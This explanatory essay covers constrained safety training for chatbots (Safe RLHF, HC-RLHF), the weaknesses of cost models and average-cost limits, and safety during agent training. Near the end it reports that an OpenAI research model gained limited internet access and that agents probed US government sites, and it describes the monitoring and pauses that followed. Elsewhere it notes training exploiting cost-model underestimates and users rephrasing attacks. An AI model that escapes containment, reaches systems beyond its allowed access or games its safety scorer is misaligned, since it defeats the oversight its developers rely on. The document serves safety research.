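Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly. A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and these can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer.

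*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) separates helpfulness from harmlessness. Crowdworkers labelled a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model $R(x,y)$, which scores response $y$ to prompt $x$. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model $C(x,y)$, which should be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Harmful responses therefore influence both models, and the reward model may learn to give a detailed criminal plan a high score that only the cost model counteracts.

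Dai and colleagues wanted $C(x,y)\le 0$ for every response. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le d .$$

The average covers the training prompts and the language model $\pi$'s responses to them. The budget $d$ is zero, or negative if the designer wants more caution. Training uses the adjustable penalty from primal-dual learning. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable penalty.

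Researchers trained a small language model, Alpaca-7B, in three rounds. The model learned to handle most of the safety-related prompts, so from the second round they attacked it, a practice called red-teaming, and added the successful attacks to the training prompts. On the evaluation prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This is good evidence of an improvement, because crowdworkers, not the cost model, judged the responses.

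### What an average allows

Suppose the cost model gives every harmless response a score of −10 and every harmful one a score of 10. A chatbot that gives a harmful response half the time has an average cost of zero, so it meets a budget of zero. Lowering the budget to −9 reduces the permitted share of harmful responses to 5%. But if the cost model scores harmful responses at only 1, the same budget permits 9%.

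The costs in an ordinary CMDP are never negative, so a limit on the average cost also limits the probability of a large one. Safe RLHF lacks this protection because its costs can be negative, which lets very harmless responses offset harmful ones, just as cautious episodes offset unsafe ones when violation is signed. Once the average cost is within the limit, the penalty for harmful responses shrinks, and training does less to remove those that remain.

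### Testing the finished model

Safe RLHF gives no probability that the finished model meets even the average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a Seldonian test, in a method called HC-RLHF. The method trains the language model with a stricter cost limit than the real one. The finished model then responds to a separate set of safety prompts, and the cost model scores the responses. HC-RLHF returns the model only if the upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the real limit.

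In the experiments, the guarantee held with 90% confidence, so at most 10% of runs of the whole procedure would return a model whose average estimated harm exceeds the budget.

The published algorithm mistakenly compares the upper limit with zero whatever the budget is, so for a budget of −12 it would accept a model with an average cost of −1. Subtracting the budget from each score before the test fixes this.

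Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by running the procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with a budget of zero and 1,000 training samples per run. Every model passed the test, and none had an average cost over budget on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 successes would be only 4%. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the 30 training sets were resampled from the same data and overlapped.

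The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the test catches unsafe models, because the test never had to reject one. This is probably because the training constraint was stricter than the test. With batches of 64 responses and 4,000 safety prompts, the constraint's formula would keep the average cost about 0.69 standard deviations below the budget, while the test requires a margin of only 0.02.

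A separate experiment compared Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF on a three-billion-parameter model, with one training run per method at each of five budgets. Safe RLHF met budgets of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, but one run per budget is too few to establish a failure rate.

When Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on three language models, the cost model still rated 1% to 3% of HC-RLHF's responses as harmful. They also had GPT-4, which played no part in the training, compare the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's response as less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties, which is a modest advantage for HC-RLHF.

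If the test fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found". This counts as safe in the proof, but the developer may then go back to the original model, which may be unsafe. For example, Alpaca-7B gave harmful responses to more than half of the evaluation prompts before its safety training.

### Dependence on the cost model

The test limits the harm that the cost model estimates, which may differ from the harm that people would suffer. Let $H(x,y)$ be the true harm on the same scale, and let $\Delta$ be the average amount by which the cost model underestimates it on the finished model's responses. Then

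$$\mathbb{E}[H]=\mathbb{E}[C]+\mathbb{E}[H-C]\;\le\;d+\Delta .$$

More safety prompts make the estimate of $\mathbb{E}[C]$ more precise but do not reduce $\Delta$. With 4,000 prompts, sampling error is already very small, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the cost model. If the cost model scores one kind of harmful advice at −10, a chatbot that gives such advice in every response will easily meet the safety constraint.

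Training can increase $\Delta$ because the language model learns to write responses with high reward and low estimated cost, including some whose cost the cost model underestimates. Offline learners have the same problem when they choose the action whose risk they underestimate most. Testing on new prompts guards against lucky results on the training prompts, but the test can still miss the cost model's errors because it uses the same cost model as training.

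Another weakness is that the comparisons do not determine the cost model's zero point. The costs, like Haroon and Fleming's safety values, are learned from comparisons, which depend only on the difference between two costs. Subtracting 5 from every cost would therefore fit the comparisons equally well. But a language model with an average cost of 3 would then have an average of −2, and would meet a budget of zero that it had previously exceeded. Dai and colleagues fixed the zero point by also training on labels that marked each response as safe or harmful. Chittepu and colleagues did not use these labels, so a user cannot tell from the comparisons alone what a budget of zero means.

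Cost models make many mistakes even with labels. The cost models from Dai and colleagues' three rounds classified 85% to 96% of test responses correctly. Human judgments are also an imperfect standard, since the crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 67% of the time.

Developers can use the cost model to guide training and have people, rather than the cost model, judge the finished model's responses. Testing the finished model is also necessary because Anthropic researchers found in 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still produce a misaligned model.

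Neither version of the test covers prompts unlike those in the safety set, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. Suppose a chatbot's average cost is −4 on ordinary prompts and 6 on attacks. If attacks make up 10% of the safety prompts, the overall average is −3 and the model passes. But the average cost is 6 for a hostile user who sends only attacks.

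### Agents that use tools

Dai and colleagues studied only single responses, not longer conversations, and many later methods do the same. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Such a constraint can reject a model that is occasionally very harmful even if its average cost is low. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts how it generates text during use. A safety test therefore has to include the adjustment, just as it would have to include a shield.

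An agent that uses tools can do harm at any step, and the small risk from each call adds up over a long task. A limit on average harm per response could therefore look strict but still allow frequent accidents.

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats tool use as a sequence of decisions with a hard monetary budget for each task. Every call has a listed price, so a simple shield could keep each task within budget by refusing any call that costs more than the amount left. Calls have no similar listed value for harm, because an action such as sending a file may be routine or a serious leak, depending on what the file contains and who receives it.

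Tool calls also contain free-form text, so the number of possible actions is unlimited, and the results of a call are partly random. A shield that has to list every state and action cannot cover such a system. The test from HC-RLHF is easier to adapt, since a developer could treat each complete task as one sample and score it for harm. The trials would have to run in an isolated copy of the real environment, so the result would depend on how closely the copy matched it. Someone would also have to recognise harm spread over hundreds of steps.

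### Safety during training

Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF do not guarantee safety during training. Both learn partly from harmful responses, and the test in HC-RLHF applies only to the model that training returns. The lack of a guarantee matters less when the text stays inside the laboratory, although annotators still have to read it. Dai and colleagues held regular meetings to support their crowdworkers' mental health.

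An agent with internet access may cause harm outside the laboratory before its training is finished. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's current precautions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI says it investigated and fixed the security gap.

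In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Monitors track everything the company's most capable research models do. If one of these models reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. OpenAI says it can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job.

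These rules cover training, but they do not provide the kind of training-time guarantee that Vignola and colleagues prove for their algorithm. OpenAI gives no limit on the probability of another breach and does not claim that its isolated environments are impossible to escape. Monitoring and halting can shorten a breach, but they only take effect after something has gone wrong. The ban on live internet access applies only during the research stage. Once a model has passed a safety review, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems.

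OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that, during its September pause in training, the company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.
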